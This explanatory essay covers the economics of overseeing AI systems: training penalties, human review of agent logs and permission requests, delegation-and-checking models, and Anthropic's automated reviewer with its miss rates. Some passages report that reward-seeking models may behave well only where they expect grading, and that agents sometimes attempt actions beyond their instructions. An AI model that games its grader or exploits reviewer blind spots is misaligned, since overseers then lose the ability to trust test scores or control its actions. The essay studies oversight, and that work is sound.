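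A principal training an AI system could try to read fewer answers and punish each shortcut more severely. A training reward is only a number, so it costs her nothing to give, and no pay floor limits how negative she can make it. But a system that learns by trial and error has to take the shortcut and get caught many times before the punishment changes its behaviour, whereas an agent who reads a contract can avoid the shortcut without ever being punished.

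If the principal reads 10% of the passing answers, a penalty of about 3.4 lowers the shortcut's average reward to 0.5, just below the 0.6 for honest repairs. If she reads 1%, the penalty has to be about 43. The rewards then vary so much that training needs roughly ten times as many answers to establish which behaviour earns more, so she reads about as many as before. Rare checks with large penalties save attention when the agent can anticipate them, but not when it is a simple learner that has to learn from examples.

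A model that has learned to take its grader into account, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*, is closer to the agent who reads the contract. It might avoid a shortcut because it has learned that the grader punishes it, even if the model has never been caught taking it. It might also behave well only where it expects the grader to look. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour could then teach the model what the grader rewards in particular settings without changing its aims. A high test score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is grading it.

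The same limitation applies when the principal decides whether to keep or replace a system. If she keeps whichever version scores best, she selects for the qualities her tests measure.

### Do people read what they approve?

Once an AI agent has been trained, people often oversee it by reading a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of oversight, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser for the user and records its actions in text and screenshots.

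In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the record. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they judged 65% correctly but took longer. The tasks also differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

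In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements to the evidence in the record and compared this interface with the original one. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the linked interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the study had so few participants that the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. When participants missed an error, their average confidence in their answer was also higher with the linked interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

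In the theory, a principal should become more accurate when checking takes less attention. These participants instead became faster and more confident. The green check marks on the list may be partly responsible, because the interface showed one whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if the report was wrong. The interface therefore reduced the effort of reading the agent's claims more than the effort of verifying them.

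Data from Anthropic, which sells coding agents, suggest even less careful checking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

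Rational inattention could explain the decline. After 50 harmless requests, a person has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, so she gains less by reading it. Fatigue would produce the same decline, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have hurt them, so people working on their own code may be more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated reviewer.

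Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent presented for approval, so they don't approve everything by habit. One plan covers many later actions, and it can be wrong just because the user wanted something else. Reading a plan is therefore more likely to change the user's decision than reading a single command.

Managers have a limited *span of control*, the number of people they can supervise well. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Judging by Anthropic's figures, the number of decisions may matter more than the number of agents. One agent that asks for permission 50 times could take up more attention than ten agents that each present one plan.

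Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that people overseeing AI agents should concentrate their attention just before actions that are important and hard to undo. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. They found clear evidence in 37 that the system records what the agent does, but only 6 made clear at which points someone or something could stop it.

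### When does a worker check the AI's answer?

An employee who uses AI is both a principal and an agent. He decides how carefully to check the AI's work, and his employer judges him by the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models his choice between doing a task himself, delegating it to the AI, and delegating it and checking the answer. If he finds an error, he redoes the task himself.

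More checking finds more errors, but each additional unit of checking finds fewer. In the version of the model that Huang and colleagues solve explicitly, checking with effort s detects an error with probability

1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs),

where α measures how good he is at spotting errors. Both he and the employer gain from success and lose from failure, but the employer has more at stake and bears only part of his effort cost. The model assumes that he knows how reliable the AI is.

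The next table uses the payoffs from Huang and colleagues' illustrations. The worker succeeds 75% of the time on his own, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. I set the worker's own effort cost at 2.5.

| Worker | What he does | Success rate | His payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | the task himself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Poor at spotting errors (α = 0.1) | delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
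| Somewhat better (α = 0.3) | delegates and checks a little | 71% | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Good at spotting errors (α = 1) | delegates and checks more | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Every worker gains from having the AI, but the employer gains only from the one who is good at spotting errors. The others check too little because checking takes more effort than it is worth to them and they ignore most of the employer's loss, not because they are lazy or overconfident.

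A better AI can lower the employer's payoff. Suppose a faster worker has an effort cost of 1 and can't spot the AI's errors at all. He gets 3.5 from doing the task himself and 3.1 from delegating it to the AI, so he does it himself. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, delegating gives him 3.8, and he switches to it completely. The task's success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

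The worker switches suddenly between delegating no tasks and delegating all of them because his payoff changes linearly with the share he delegates. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if each additional task he delegates adds more cost than the last.

If the employer can observe checking, she can reward it. Huang and colleagues find that this leads more workers to check, but how much the reward helps depends on their ability. In the table, the most profitable reward for the worker with α = 0.1 would raise the employer's payoff only from 4.9 to about 5.2, which is less than she would get if he worked without the AI.

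Huang and colleagues also fit the model to data from one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 45% of cases when working alone and 39% when working with the AI, while the AI alone matched it in 37%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. This fits the pattern of a worker who saves effort but loses some accuracy. However, the clinician's accuracy with and without the AI differed by only two cases, and the researchers present the result as an illustration of the model, not a test of it.

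### More work than people can check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem of costly checking to the whole economy. In their model, a task's cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

wage × time until the result is known / experience.

A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good choice. An experienced person can judge sooner, which lowers the cost of verification, but may also charge more. If twice the experience comes with more than twice the wage, verification becomes more expensive.

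A firm automates a task if the AI costs less than a person. It can afford to verify the work if the verification cost is below a limit set by the task's value. Only AI work that meets both conditions adds to useful output. Other AI work may look productive but fail to do what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues predict that the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to verify will widen. Firms will still have reason to use unverified AI, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the risk. The researchers also expect a shortage of skilled checkers, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI is taking over.

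The prediction of a widening gap follows almost directly from the assumption that computing power lowers the cost of automation but doesn't affect the cost of verification. Tomašev and colleagues point out that machines can check some work, such as mathematical proofs and formally verified code. Catalini and colleagues count any check a machine can do as ordinary automated work, so their verification cost covers only the checks that still need a person. The model therefore describes a real bottleneck, but it doesn't predict how much work people will still have to check.

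Catalini and colleagues' measure of the gap can also mislead. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 at low cost, people can afford to verify 50, and 30 are in both groups. The measure is 60 minus 50, a gap of 10 tasks, but 30 automated tasks would go unverified.

The model also assumes the principal verifies either all of a task or none of it, but a principal who doesn't have enough attention to check every answer can check a sample. A sample may be especially informative with AI, because many copies of the same AI model are likely to make similar mistakes.

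### Who checks the automated reviewer?

Another way to save human attention is to have one AI system check another. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an agent's proposed actions if it classifies them as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the same commands that the paid testers saw, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Like the rating software in Li and Yang's call centre, it also avoids part of the commitment problem, as long as nobody switches it off.

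Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer runs a quick check to flag suspicious actions, then a slower check on only the flagged ones. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But of the actions that really exceeded the agent's instructions, the two checks together missed 17%, while the first alone missed 6.6%. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. The interface with the green check marks, by contrast, relied on those explanations.

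The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic had few examples because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to recognise it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the reviewer where mistakes would be very serious.

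Adding a second reviewer may not make oversight safer, because two reviewers can miss the same things. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence when AI systems check each other. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the extreme case of two graders that pass everything and therefore agree 100% of the time. In the public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only 4 of 63 clearly showed that the system checking an agent's work was independent of the agent.

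People's mistakes can also overlap with those of an automated reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Having both check every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0%, with the automated reviewer alone, to 89.6%.

People may therefore use their attention better by testing the reviewer than by repeating its work. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. At the rates in the experiment, a person would have to read about 175,000 approved commands to catch one the reviewer missed. A random sample is also a poor way to measure the reviewer. In Jarmak's example, 2% of an agent's outputs have defects, so a sample of 100 contains about two, and a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A test set with 40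 known examples each of routine, borderline and defective work gives a much better estimate for about the same amount of reading, although someone first has to find the defective examples.
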